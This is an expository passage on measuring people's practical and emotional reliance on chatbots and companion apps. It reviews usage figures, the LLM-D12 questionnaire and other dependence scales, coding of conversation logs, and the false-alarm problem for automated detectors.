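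These figures can all be right. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with an assistant in a month, and 20 of them turn to it twice when they are upset. Then 20% of users have used it emotionally, but only 40 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.8%, were emotional. Now suppose one of the other 80 people starts treating it as a partner and has 500 conversations with it instead of 50, all of them emotional. The share of users rises to 21%, while the share of conversations rises to about 10%. The share of users includes everyone who has used the assistant this way even once, while the share of conversations depends mostly on how much the heaviest users talk.

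OpenAI's estimates of heightened attachment show the same gap, since the share of weekly users (0.15%) was five times the share of messages. The time window also matters, because most weekly counts will miss someone who confides in a chatbot twice a year, while a survey about the past year will include them.

Sorting messages by topic also misses some emotional use, because someone who asks for help with wording, as in the example of the sister's angry message, may actually want reassurance. So although the 1.9% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often people talk to ChatGPT about their relationships, it is a poor estimate of how often they use it for comfort.

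The number of people attached to a product is more useful for deciding scope than the percentage. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate, so the estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week. A companion app with half a million users could not reach that number even if all of them were attached to it. If a safety team excused a large assistant because only a small percentage of its use is emotional, it would leave out more people than many companion products have as users.

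### Companions as assistants, and assistants as companions

The marketing test would still work if people who wanted company used companion apps and people who wanted help used assistants. Manoli and colleagues examined this by surveying 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewing 30 of them. Each person ranked 16 roles, such as tool, friend and therapist, by how well they described the chatbot, with 16 as the highest rank.

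| Role | ChatGPT users, mean rank | Replika users, mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Marketing clearly predicts part of how users see a chatbot. ChatGPT's users ranked "assistant" first and Replika's ranked "friend" first, as the researchers had expected. But Replika's users ranked "advisor" second and "assistant" level with "partner". In the interviews, people described confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika for help with writing.

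Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally on average, but their rankings of "partner" varied more. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.3 for "partner" and about 3.7 for "assistant". Random ranking would produce about 4.6, so users were probably divided over "partner", with some placing it near the top and others near the bottom. An assessor could learn little from a label such as "companion app" about which of these groups a particular user belongs to.

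The two groups of users were also more alike than their choice of product might suggest. Replika's users reported more depression and had lower incomes and less education, but the groups did not differ reliably in anxiety, or in loneliness after correction for multiple comparisons. They trusted their chatbots' competence about equally, though Replika's users reported far more love for theirs (6.6 against 2.4).

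This study shows that the roles overlap but not how much. A ranking shows which role fits best, not how often a person uses the chatbot in that role, so a ChatGPT user who ranks "friend" eleventh may never treat it as one. The researchers also recruited heavy users, partly through online groups devoted to each chatbot, and casual users may mix the roles less.

Relationships that began with practical work are a more serious problem for the marketing test. In "My Boyfriend is AI" (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab analysed 1,506 popular posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 10% of the posts described a relationship that had developed unintentionally from other uses, often practical ones, while 6.5% described someone who had deliberately sought an AI companion. ChatGPT was the partner in 37% of the posts and Replika in fewer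 than 2%.

These percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general. They are shares of posts, and only about a sixth of the posts give either account of how the relationship began. Replika users have a large forum of their own, which partly explains why so few appear in this one. People also tend to describe a romance as something they stumbled into, so studies that follow users over a year are better evidence of drift. Even so, the posts show that people form romantic attachments to a product sold for work, and that some of them did not intend to when they opened it. An assessor who relied on marketing would have missed these cases.

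### An assistant with a persona

Marlow is a hypothetical product that its maker sells as a planner for busy students. It remembers earlier conversations and speaks aloud. Users name it and choose from six personalities, including a supportive older sibling.

Marlow may need a companion assessment even though it is marketed as a productivity tool. Its memory satisfies one of the three conditions in New York's Article 47, and a student's conversation with the older sibling persona about a row with a flatmate probably satisfies the condition about personal dialogue. The remaining condition could depend on a single line in the persona's instructions. If the sibling asks, unprompted, how the student is feeling, Marlow meets the definition. Its maker could still claim the exemption for products primarily designed and marketed for efficiency. A lawyer might well advise that the law does not cover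 Marlow, but that would not show that students will not come to depend on it.

A capability test would cover Marlow, because its voice and personality are human-like features and its memory allows a relationship to continue from one day to the next. California's exemption would not help for long, since students can talk to Marlow about anything. For users under 18, New York's new law would cover Marlow even without the personalities. The law would also restrict the memory, because the New York State Senate classed using personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier as an unsafe feature. For example, if a 16-year-old told Marlow about a row, Marlow could not bring it up a week later.

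The use test can't be applied before launch without a pilot. A pilot with a few hundred students would give an early answer if the company surveyed them as well as counting conversations. It might show, for example, that 3% of conversations were emotional but that 15% of students had turned to Marlow when upset. The personality students choose would be a weaker clue, because some will pick the older sibling because it is funny, and others will confide in the plainest personality.

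The three tests work best in different roles. Any product marketed as a companion should be in scope, but products marketed as something else should not be excluded for that reason alone. Capability should trigger a short screening, with a pilot survey and a check of how the product responds when a user is upset. It should not trigger a full assessment by itself, because the safety team would then have to assess every chatbot capable of polite conversation. How people use the product should then determine whether it gets a full assessment.

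This arrangement lets some products launch before anyone knows how people will use them, so the company has to repeat the screening. It makes sense to do this when the product changes. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment when an update materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance, and giving Marlow a memory it previously lacked would surely qualify. People's use can also change while the software stays the same, and a survey a few months after launch would catch that.

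Even with Marlow in scope as a possible companion, the screening should also cover students like Ana, who would be using the product as advertised.

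## Measuring the two kinds of reliance with questionnaires

A pilot survey for a product like Marlow has to identify both students who can't choose a course without it and students who confide in it at night. If the company wrote its own questions, it would have nothing to compare the answers with. Researchers have published several questionnaires, and one, LLM-D12, scores each kind of reliance separately. The evidence that these scores measure two different things comes mostly from a statistical method called factor analysis.

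### How factor analysis tells one trait from two

Suppose a survey asks 500 people whether they agree with six statements, three about relying on a chatbot for decisions and three about using it for company. If a single trait, such as general dependence on chatbots, explained all the answers, people who agreed with one statement would tend to agree with the other five. If there were two traits, an answer about decisions would predict the other answers about decisions well and the answers about company less well.

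The analysis starts from the correlation between every pair of questions. Suppose questions on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and questions on different subjects at 0.3. The aim is to find a small number of hidden traits, called factors, that could produce this pattern. One factor fits poorly because it predicts roughly the same correlation for every pair. Two factors fit well, and their correlation with each other is estimated at 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. Each question has a loading, which is its correlation with its factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the differences in people's answers that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 means 64%.

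Researchers usually begin with an exploratory analysis, in which the program finds the groups of questions. They then run a confirmatory analysis, ideally with different respondents, in which they fix the groups in advance and check how closely the model reproduces the correlations between answers.

The method sorts questions, not people, so it can find two separate factors even when most people who score high on one also score high on the other. Height and weight are likewise different measurements, even though tall people tend to be heavier. The method can't detect a trait that the questions don't cover, so its results depend a good deal on which questions the researchers write and which they discard.

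### From 26 statements to 12

Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 statements on four themes: personal relevance (such as feeling understood), one-sided bonding, productivity, and decision-making. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), thinking of the language model they use most. The team analysed answers from 526 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. On average, these participants rated their frequency of use at 8.5 out of 10.

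The team dropped seven statements because agreement with them did not rise steadily with the rest of a person's score. It dropped seven more after an exploratory analysis of half the sample, either because they fitted neither factor well or because they overlapped in ways that two factors couldn't explain. That left two subscales of six statements each:

- **Instrumental dependency** includes "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy".
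- **Relationship dependency** includes "I share details about my private life with it" and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".

Adding up the answers gives a score from 6 to 36 on each subscale. The scale has no cut-off above which a score counts as a problem.

In the confirmatory test on the other half of the sample, 263 people, the two-factor model fitted reasonably well. Forcing all 12 statements onto one factor raised chi-square, a measure of misfit, from 134 to 508. The answers within each subscale also agreed closely with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 good.

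### How firm the split is

The comparison with a one-factor model is a weak test, because such a model will fit badly unless the two traits are nearly identical. It shows that instrumental and relationship dependency differ, but not by how much. The team ran two other tests of how much they differ.

One test of whether the two subscales measure different traits uses the average variance extracted, which is the average of the squared loadings in a subscale. A subscale passes if this average exceeds the squared correlation between the two factors, because its statements then have more in common with their own trait than the two traits have with each other. The squared correlation was 0.503. The relationship subscale passed easily, at 0.659, but the instrumental subscale passed only narrowly, at 0.504. It would have failed if the loading of its weakest statement, about feeling rewarded when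 completing tasks with the model, had been 0.56 instead of 0.569 and nothing else had changed.

The other test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), calculated in the same way as dividing 0.3 by 0.6 in the example above. It was 0.589, well under the usual limit of 0.85. Both tests estimate how strongly the two traits are correlated. A squared correlation of 0.503 means a correlation of 0.71, while the HTMT estimate is 0.59, so the two traits share between a third and a half of their variation. They are distinct, but an assessor can expect many people who score high on one to score fairly high on the other.

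The discarded statements weaken the case further. The exploratory analysis first pointed to three factors. Several of the statements the team then removed were about getting more done, and they correlated with one another more than two factors could explain. Functional reliance may therefore have two parts, relying on a chatbot to make decisions and using it to produce more work. Four of the six statements in the finished subscale are about decisions, so a translator who runs every document through a chatbot but makes up her own mind about everything else could get a low score.

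The seven statements removed first were also all reverse-worded, so that agreeing meant being less dependent. One read "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding." Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that many of the discarded statements resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time, and they take this as a sign that dependency on language models is new. The awkward wording explains the removals at least as well. People have trouble with reversed statements in many kinds of questionnaires, and only one of the eight in the original list survived. The result doesn't show that loss of control plays no part in dependence on chatbots, because the scale largely no longer measures it.

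Some of the relationship subscale's consistency also comes from repeated wording. The two statements with the highest loadings (0.94 and 0.93) both begin "It helps me feel less alone".

The most important weakness for an assessor is that the two subscales cover different stages of reliance. Three of the instrumental statements concern feelings (confidence, pleasure and unease), and two of them are about how it feels to make decisions *without* the model. None of the relationship statements is about being without the model. The instrumental subscale therefore partly measures dependence, while the relationship subscale measures something closer to attachment and emotional use. Equal scores, such as 30 on each, would not mean that a person is equally dependent in both ways.

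Instrumental scores tracked scores on an internet addiction test more closely than relationship scores did. This may be because only the instrumental subscale includes statements about unease and losing track of time, which would also fit in an internet addiction test. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that functional reliance is more like an addiction.

### The same scale in other samples

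The two factors have also been found in translated versions of the scale. Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model*, found them among 402 German-speaking users. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found them among 387 Turkish adults, nearly all with a university education, after dropping the last reverse-worded statement, about using the model "solely as a tool". They suggest that the wording may have confused people, or that users find it hard to separate the practical side of a chatbot from the social side. Tanaka, Furutani and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Version of the Large Language Model*, have since produced a Japanese version. Members of the original team took part in all three translations, so a test by researchers with no stake in the scale would be more useful than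 a fourth translation.

The subscales' links to other traits vary more between samples than their structure does. In Britain, people who enjoyed effortful thinking scored slightly lower on instrumental dependency, but not on relationship dependency. In the German sample, they scored lower on relationship dependency instead, and in the Turkish sample neither subscale showed a reliable link. Typical scores also differ. The published averages for each statement add up to an instrumental score of about 21 in Britain and 14 in Turkey. A score of 18 is therefore below average in the British sample and above average in the Turkish one, so a company that wants to call a score high needs figures from users like its own.

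The subscales' different links to attachment style are better evidence that they capture a real difference. Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Attached to the Algorithm*, gave LLM-D12 and a questionnaire on adult attachment to 515 university staff and students. Adults high in avoidance are uncomfortable depending on others, while those high in anxiety worry about being left. Instrumental dependency was highest in people high in avoidance, and relationship dependency was highest in people high in both avoidance and anxiety. Younger adults also had higher relationship dependency, but instrumental dependency did not vary with age. A single total score would have hidden these patterns. The avoidance finding also suggests that some task use has a social motive, since a person who hates asking colleagues for help can ask a chatbot instead.

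Factor analysis doesn't show whether users themselves fall into groups. *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them* (Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya, 2026) sorted 526 UK users, apparently the original sample, into two groups using both subscales and their attitudes to language models. One group had higher relationship dependency, a warmer attitude to the models, and more depression and anxiety. The other used the models pragmatically and had little relational reliance. Relational reliance therefore seems to separate users, but because everyone answered only once, the depression and anxiety may have come before the reliance.

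### What each scale counts as a problem

LLM-D12 is one of many scales, and two people who score as dependent on different scales may have little in common. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026) reviewed this literature and sorted its measures into three groups by the content of their questions: compulsive use, overreliance on a chatbot for thinking, and emotional dependence. The last two roughly match functional and socio-emotional reliance. Compulsive use can occur with either, because a person may be unable to stop asking for advice or for comfort.

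The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is one of the questionnaires that measure compulsive use. It adapts the American psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder, and its 11 items cover problems such as lost sleep, hidden use and giving up other activities. It does not score practical and emotional use separately.

Shorter scales measure dependence as one trait. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, mainly about seeking information, completing tasks and how intensively people use the chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tests the scale in Spanish and also lists excessive trust in the chatbot's answers and difficulty functioning without it. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* uses a five-item scale from Peru that also gives a single score. One factor is a reasonable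 result for either scale, but it isn't evidence against separating functional from socio-emotional reliance, because a questionnaire with few or no questions about companionship is unlikely to produce a factor for it.

Li and colleagues' scale does separate the two kinds of reliance, into a functional part and an existential part. The functional part covers efficiency, task performance and help with decisions. The scale's developers drew on theories of addiction for the existential part, so unlike LLM-D12, the scale treats emotional reliance as a possible addiction from the start.

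The Affective Dependence Scale came from research on relationships between people. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* adapts items from it, and from a scale about robots, into five statements for a survey of 1,622 teenagers. Their alpha was 0.948, which is very high for five items and may mean that they measure much the same thing. Items written about a spouse don't always suit a chatbot. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, for example, included an item about the emptiness a person feels when the chatbot "distances itself", which a chatbot seldom does. But the scale also covers whether people could bear to lose access, which LLM-D12's relationship subscale leaves out.

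| Scale | What raises the score | Separate scores for functional and socio-emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | Leaning on the model for decisions; treating it as company | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' scale | Reliance for tasks and decisions; reliance for identity, feelings and company | Yes |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, loss of control, conflict with the rest of life | No |
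| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Heavy use for information and tasks, difficulty without it | No |
| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted | Needing a bond with the chatbot, distress at losing it | No, emotional only |

Ana would score high on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale and low on the adapted Affective Dependence Scale, and Ben would do the reverse. If one company used the first scale and another used the second, their reported rates of "AI dependence" would not be comparable.

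Cut-offs are as unsettled as definitions. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers*, which covers researchers who use AI, calls a score high if it falls in the top quarter of the sample, but stresses that a high score is not a diagnosis. It could hardly be one, because this rule puts a quarter of the original sample in the high group even if none of them has a problem.

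### Dependent by their own account

Milton and colleagues asked participants whether they were dependent and also gave them items from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, the Affective Dependence Scale and other measures. The 74 participants who called themselves dependent scored on the "disagree" side overall on every dependence scale, as did everyone else.

The individual answers show where participants' views of themselves differed from the scales' results. The typical dependent participant agreed that they became "fully absorbed" when using a chatbot, but disagreed that they relied on chatbots too much or felt uneasy or upset without them, and strongly disagreed that they were emotionally dependent on them. These participants seem to have accepted that they were dependent, but not that their dependence was excessive or emotional.

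In their own words, participants described a more practical kind of reliance. Milton and colleagues identified delegation, efficiency and chronic use, which meant turning to a chatbot first and for everything. One programmer now reviewed the chatbot's code instead of writing his or her own, partly because spending hours on a problem unaided no longer seemed worth it. Participants also felt they were losing skills, and some had begun to doubt they had ever had them. Scales modelled on addiction cover cravings and neglected hobbies, so they would miss most of this. LLM-D12, which the researchers did not use, would have detected the reliance on chatbots for decisions, but it has no statement about losing a skill.

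The mismatch may instead mean that the scales were right and the 74 were using the word "dependent" loosely. The questionnaire reminded participants that a person can be "dependent" on glasses, so some may have meant no more than that. People also adopt such labels easily. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* describes an experiment with 824 adults in which many Instagram users without real symptoms were willing to call themselves addicted after researchers suggested it. Milton and colleagues had no outside measure, such as grades or a friend's account, to show whether the scales or the participants' own descriptions were more accurate. Still, fading skills and self-doubt are specific complaints that participants raised without a scale to prompt them, so an assessor should ask about both.

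### The dispute over chatbot addiction

Some researchers think that scales for chatbot addiction shouldn't exist yet. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They hold that calling a behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots had not provided it. They think that wrongly applying the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. The psychologist Loscalzo, in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, lists chatbot dependence and "milk tea addiction" as recent cases of treating ordinary behaviour as illness, and warns that this habit damages the credibility of the whole field. The scales for gaming and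 social media met similar objections.

Other researchers reply that some users show the signs of addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 online posts and comments in which people described chatbots dominating their thoughts, interfering with daily responsibilities and proving hard to give up. These accounts are evidence of impaired control, which Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had asked for. The posts show that such cases exist but not how common they are, because people who write about being unable to quit are not typical users.

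Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, go further and propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. They rely on early clinical observations and describe psychosis as a rare outcome, so their argument supports watching vulnerable users closely but not calling heavy use in general an addiction. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible mechanisms of compulsive use without proposing a formal diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that no official diagnosis exists for addiction to social chatbots.

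The critics are right that someone who shows only the milder signs, such as preoccupation, can have a high total score. Their argument is less persuasive as a reason to stop asking the questions. A safety team can learn that Chi has tried to cut down and failed without deciding whether Chi has an addiction. Some of the most useful items in this literature come from the addiction scales, because those are the scales that cover control and consequences, and an assessor can use the items individually.

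### Ana, Ben and Chi answer LLM-D12

The answers below are invented, but they fit the three users. The scores for "solely a tool" are already reversed, so a high number means the person disagreed.

| Statement, shortened | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident deciding without it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Loses track of time in it | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks feel more rewarding with it | 4 | 3 | 3 |
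| Asks it even when able to decide alone | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Goes to it first for decisions | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Uneasy deciding without it | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Instrumental score** | **28** | **15** | **20** |
| Shares private life | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Treats it as a companion | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Feels less alone when needing to talk | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| It adds to social life | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Solely a tool (reversed) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
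| Less need to talk to others | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Relationship score** | **9** | **31** | **21** |
| **Total** | **37** | **46** | **41** |

Ben has the highest total and by far the highest relationship score, although his friendships haven't changed. Chi, who has stopped calling friends, scores ten points lower on the relationship subscale. Two statements account for most of the gap. Ben calls the chatbot a companion, whereas Chi only opens it when something goes wrong. Ben also says that it adds to his social life, and the scale counts this benefit towards dependency. Chi gets the lowest possible score on that statement because Chi has hardly any social life left to add to. Chi scores higher than Ben only on the last statement, about needing other people less, which carries one-sixth of the weight.

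Ana's results show why the two scores should stay separate. Her total is the lowest of the three, although she is the one who feels uneasy without the chatbot. The total hides this, but her instrumental score of 28 is well above the British average of about 21. The split doesn't have to separate the two kinds of reliance perfectly to be useful here.

LLM-D12 has another limitation for a companion product. Its instructions name ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and most of the British sample typed on computers. On an app whose characters introduce themselves as friends, nearly everyone might agree that they treat the model as a companion, so that statement would not distinguish one user from another. The original study also included no one under 18. A company would have to test the scale on its own users before relying on the scores, and separately on teenagers if it admits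 them.

It could make up for much of what is missing with a few extra questions, which it should report one by one:

- How would you feel if this app were unavailable for a month?
- Have you tried to use it less and failed?
- Has using it cost you sleep, work or time with friends?
- Is there anything you used to do well that you now find hard without it?

Ben and Chi would probably answer the second and third questions differently. The first would show whether Ben depends on the app, and the last is meant for people like Ana.

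A user's scores can differ between two sittings even when their reliance hasn't changed, which makes it hard to track one person by repeating the questionnaire a few months later. When Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave the Turkish version to 55 people twice, a week apart, the scores correlated at 0.70 on the instrumental subscale and 0.68 on the relational one. Reliance probably changes little in a week, so much of the difference was noise. Scores on each subscale had a standard deviation of roughly 5.5 points, judging by the published figures for the individual statements. Multiplying that by the square root of 2 × (1 − 0.70) gives the typical chance difference between two sittings, a little over 4 points, and a real change has to be about twice as large to be distinguished from chance. If Chi's relationship score had risen from 13 in the homework months to 21 now, an assessor looking at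 those two numbers alone could not be confident that anything had changed. The average of several hundred users varies much less by chance, so repeated surveys can show a company that its users are becoming more emotionally reliant well before they can show which users are.

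## Finding reliance in conversation records

A company that holds Chi's conversations is more likely to notice the drift than one that gives Chi a questionnaire twice, because the dated messages would show questions about homework becoming rarer and messages about bad days becoming more common. Records also capture habits that most people couldn't report accurately, such as how many times last month they asked a chatbot whether they were overreacting. Transcripts include the chatbot's replies too, so they would show whether it kept offering to decide for Ana, while a questionnaire might show only that she is uneasy deciding alone.

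Researchers can follow the same people's chatbot use for years. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and gave researchers 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. They also answered a survey about their use, and the most common purpose they reported was learning and education (71%). Researchers with both the survey and the conversations can compare what people say they use a chatbot for with what they typed.

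### What the records leave out

The biggest gap in conversation records is the user's life outside the chat. Chi has stopped calling friends, but a transcript contains this only if Chi mentions it. The records also leave out use of other products. If Ben moved his evening conversations to a rival app, his log would look as if he had lost interest in chatbots.

Role-play causes the opposite problem, because the log can express feelings the user doesn't have. A user who writes "I can't live without you" may be speaking as a fictional character. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing role-play unconnected with the user's real identity and transcripts too short to be meaningful. This filter kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. An assessor who skipped this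 step on a product like Character.AI would mostly be measuring role-play and transcripts too short to be meaningful.

But excluding all role-play also excludes some real distress. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude that included a group of long role-plays about suicide, abuse and panic attacks. Two users in that group either briefly disclosed real distress or said outright that they were using the story to work through a trauma.

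People who donate their conversations also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI logs with other companion users in the same survey. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbot for longer, disclosed more to it and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results for that likelihood. Without this correction, rates measured in donated transcripts may be too high, especially for personal disclosure.

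Some researchers deliberately select cases of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and includes only logs that showed signs of delusion. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events described in the logs, which is stronger evidence of harm than a transcript alone. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because it excludes people who weren't harmed.

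### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks is the most detailed scheme for coding companion conversations. Nguyen and colleagues designed it to separate how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens as a result. For the reliance part, they searched about 600 papers, kept 44, and turned the ideas in them into 14 behaviours that a reader could see in a single message. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred in the 114 transcripts they then coded.

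| Behaviour | What the user does | Messages | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Discloses something personally meaningful | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend, a partner or a being with feelings | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Turns to it for comfort, relief or closeness | 178 | 16 |
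| Emotional deference | Gives it authority over feelings or serious personal judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Role-adherence distress | Gets upset when it steps out of its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Picks up a mood from what it writes | 32 | 9 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
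| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Uses it to fill a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| No need to talk to others | Wants less human company because of it | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

Several of these match statements in LLM-D12's relationship subscale almost word for word. The label "emotional dependence" is misleading because thanking the chatbot for some relief is enough to qualify. Such thanks show ordinary socio-emotional reliance and give no sign that the person would struggle without the chatbot.

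The 35 harms come from a separate search, which produced 69 papers on relationships between people and between people and AI. Twenty harms, such as sadness or loss of confidence, affect the individual. Ten affect a particular relationship, and five, such as isolation, affect the person's wider social life. A bad experience counts as a harm only if the relationship with the chatbot caused it or made it worse. If Chi writes that an exam went badly, the exam result is not a harm, but feeling worthless because of the chatbot's reply would be.

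The two lists overlap more than the design intends. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which it defines as an excessive reliance or a bond with bad effects. The researchers report that emotional dependence occurred with dependency 11 times, but some of those cases may be the same thing labeled twice. Dependency and attachment account for 24 of the 117 harms they recorded. An assessor testing whether reliance leads to harm should leave both out of the harm count.

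### What 114 transcripts contained

The transcripts came from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Nguyen and colleagues had first removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play. Between three and five people labelled every user message in each remaining transcript, and a label was kept if most of them agreed on it. Their agreement before discussion was reasonable, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the behaviours (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was lowest for compulsive return, at 0.53.

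At least one of the 14 behaviours occurred in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 messages. Harms occurred in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

Most of the 9.8% comes from very few people. Five transcripts contained 755 of the 1,243 messages that showed any of the behaviours (60.7%), and two of those five contained 43%. A typical transcript with any such message had four. Without the two heaviest users, the rate per message could have been quite different, but the share of transcripts with any such message would hardly have changed. A company that reports one number from its logs should report the share of users who show the behaviours, and show how unevenly the messages are spread among them.

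Emotional overreliance requires compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance, so the 63.2% figure does not mean that nearly two-thirds of users were emotionally overreliant. Fifty-eight of the 72 transcripts behind that figure include the "genuine companion" behaviour. One of the researchers' examples is a user who asked the chatbot to tell a story about its life as a spy, which is an intended use of an app full of characters. The behaviours closest to the definition are much rarer. Exclusivity claims appeared in five of the 114 transcripts, no longer needing to talk to others in five, and compulsive return in one.

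The 12 transcripts with harms vary just as much. One had a divorce label, and another was a brief conversation in which a user and a chatbot didn't share a sense of humour. A man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and became angry when it responded by asking his name. A woman with family troubles felt worse after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because the advice reminded her that she couldn't afford one. Her distress was real, but many clinicians would have wanted the chatbot to give that advice.

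Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared in the transcripts, including isolation, social exclusion and depression. These are among the harms people fear most from companion products, but transcripts are a poor place to look for them. Someone drifting away from friends may not mention it, so the absence of isolation from the transcripts is weak evidence that it is rare.

### Deference crosses the line between the two kinds of reliance

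Emotional deference means relying on the chatbot's judgement about an emotional matter. One user kept asking a character called Psychologist whether he should go on contacting a girl he liked. Another told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and it went badly. Both were handing over a decision, as Ana does, but the decision concerned the kind of thing Ben confides. Neither "functional" nor "socio-emotional" fully describes this reliance, because the users wanted an answer more than comfort, but to an emotional question.

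An assessor could avoid forcing the choice by recording what the user wants from the chatbot (a judgement, some work or some comfort) separately from the subject. This matters because, of the five most common behaviours, deference had the strongest link with harm relative to how often it occurred. Nguyen and colleagues found 87 messages showing deference and 20 pairings of deference with a harm, or 23 pairings per hundred messages. The rate was 14 for emotional dependence, 10 for parasocial trust, 6 for treating the chatbot as a companion and 4 for sharing one's private life. One message can be in several pairings and all the pairings come from 12 people, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. Still, six of those 12 people were using the chatbot as an adviser or coach, on products best known for simulated friendship and romance.

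### How well a program can find the behaviours

Five people can read 114 transcripts, but a company's daily traffic is too much for them, so Nguyen and colleagues built 14 detectors, one for each behaviour. Each detector prompts a language model with a definition of the behaviour, the message to classify and up to five messages on either side, and the model answers yes or no. The team ran three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7) on its own machines so that no conversation went to an outside company.

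The team judged the detectors mainly by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector flags). They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its average across "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a satisfactory detector.

That result is somewhat inflated. For each behaviour, the team tried 24 combinations of model and prompt on the same transcripts and reported the best, so part of the top combination's lead is luck. Some high scores also rest on very few people. The detector for attachment distress scored 0.955, but that behaviour occurred in only two transcripts, so the score may only show that the detector works on two people's writing.

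Every detector had a recall of zero for compulsive return and for no longer needing to talk to others. There were only six examples of the two behaviours together, so this doesn't prove that a model could never find them. But these behaviours would best separate Chi from Ben. Compulsive return is probably easier to find from when someone opens the app, together with a survey question about failed attempts to cut down.

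### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

A detector that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in real use when the behaviour is rarer there. The team tested each detector on a sample with one message showing the behaviour for every four that didn't. In the transcripts, only 87 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 146, showed emotional deference.

The best deference detector scored 0.931. Suppose that its precision and recall were both 0.931, which would give that score:

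1. In a test with 100 real cases and 400 other messages, it would flag 93 real cases and raise about 7 false alarms.
2. Seven false alarms in 400 messages is a false-positive rate of about 1.7%.
3. In the full set of transcripts, it would flag 81 of the 87 real cases.
4. It would also wrongly flag about 1.7% of the other 12,639 messages, which is 218.
5. Of the 299 messages flagged, 81 would be real, so its precision would be about 27%.

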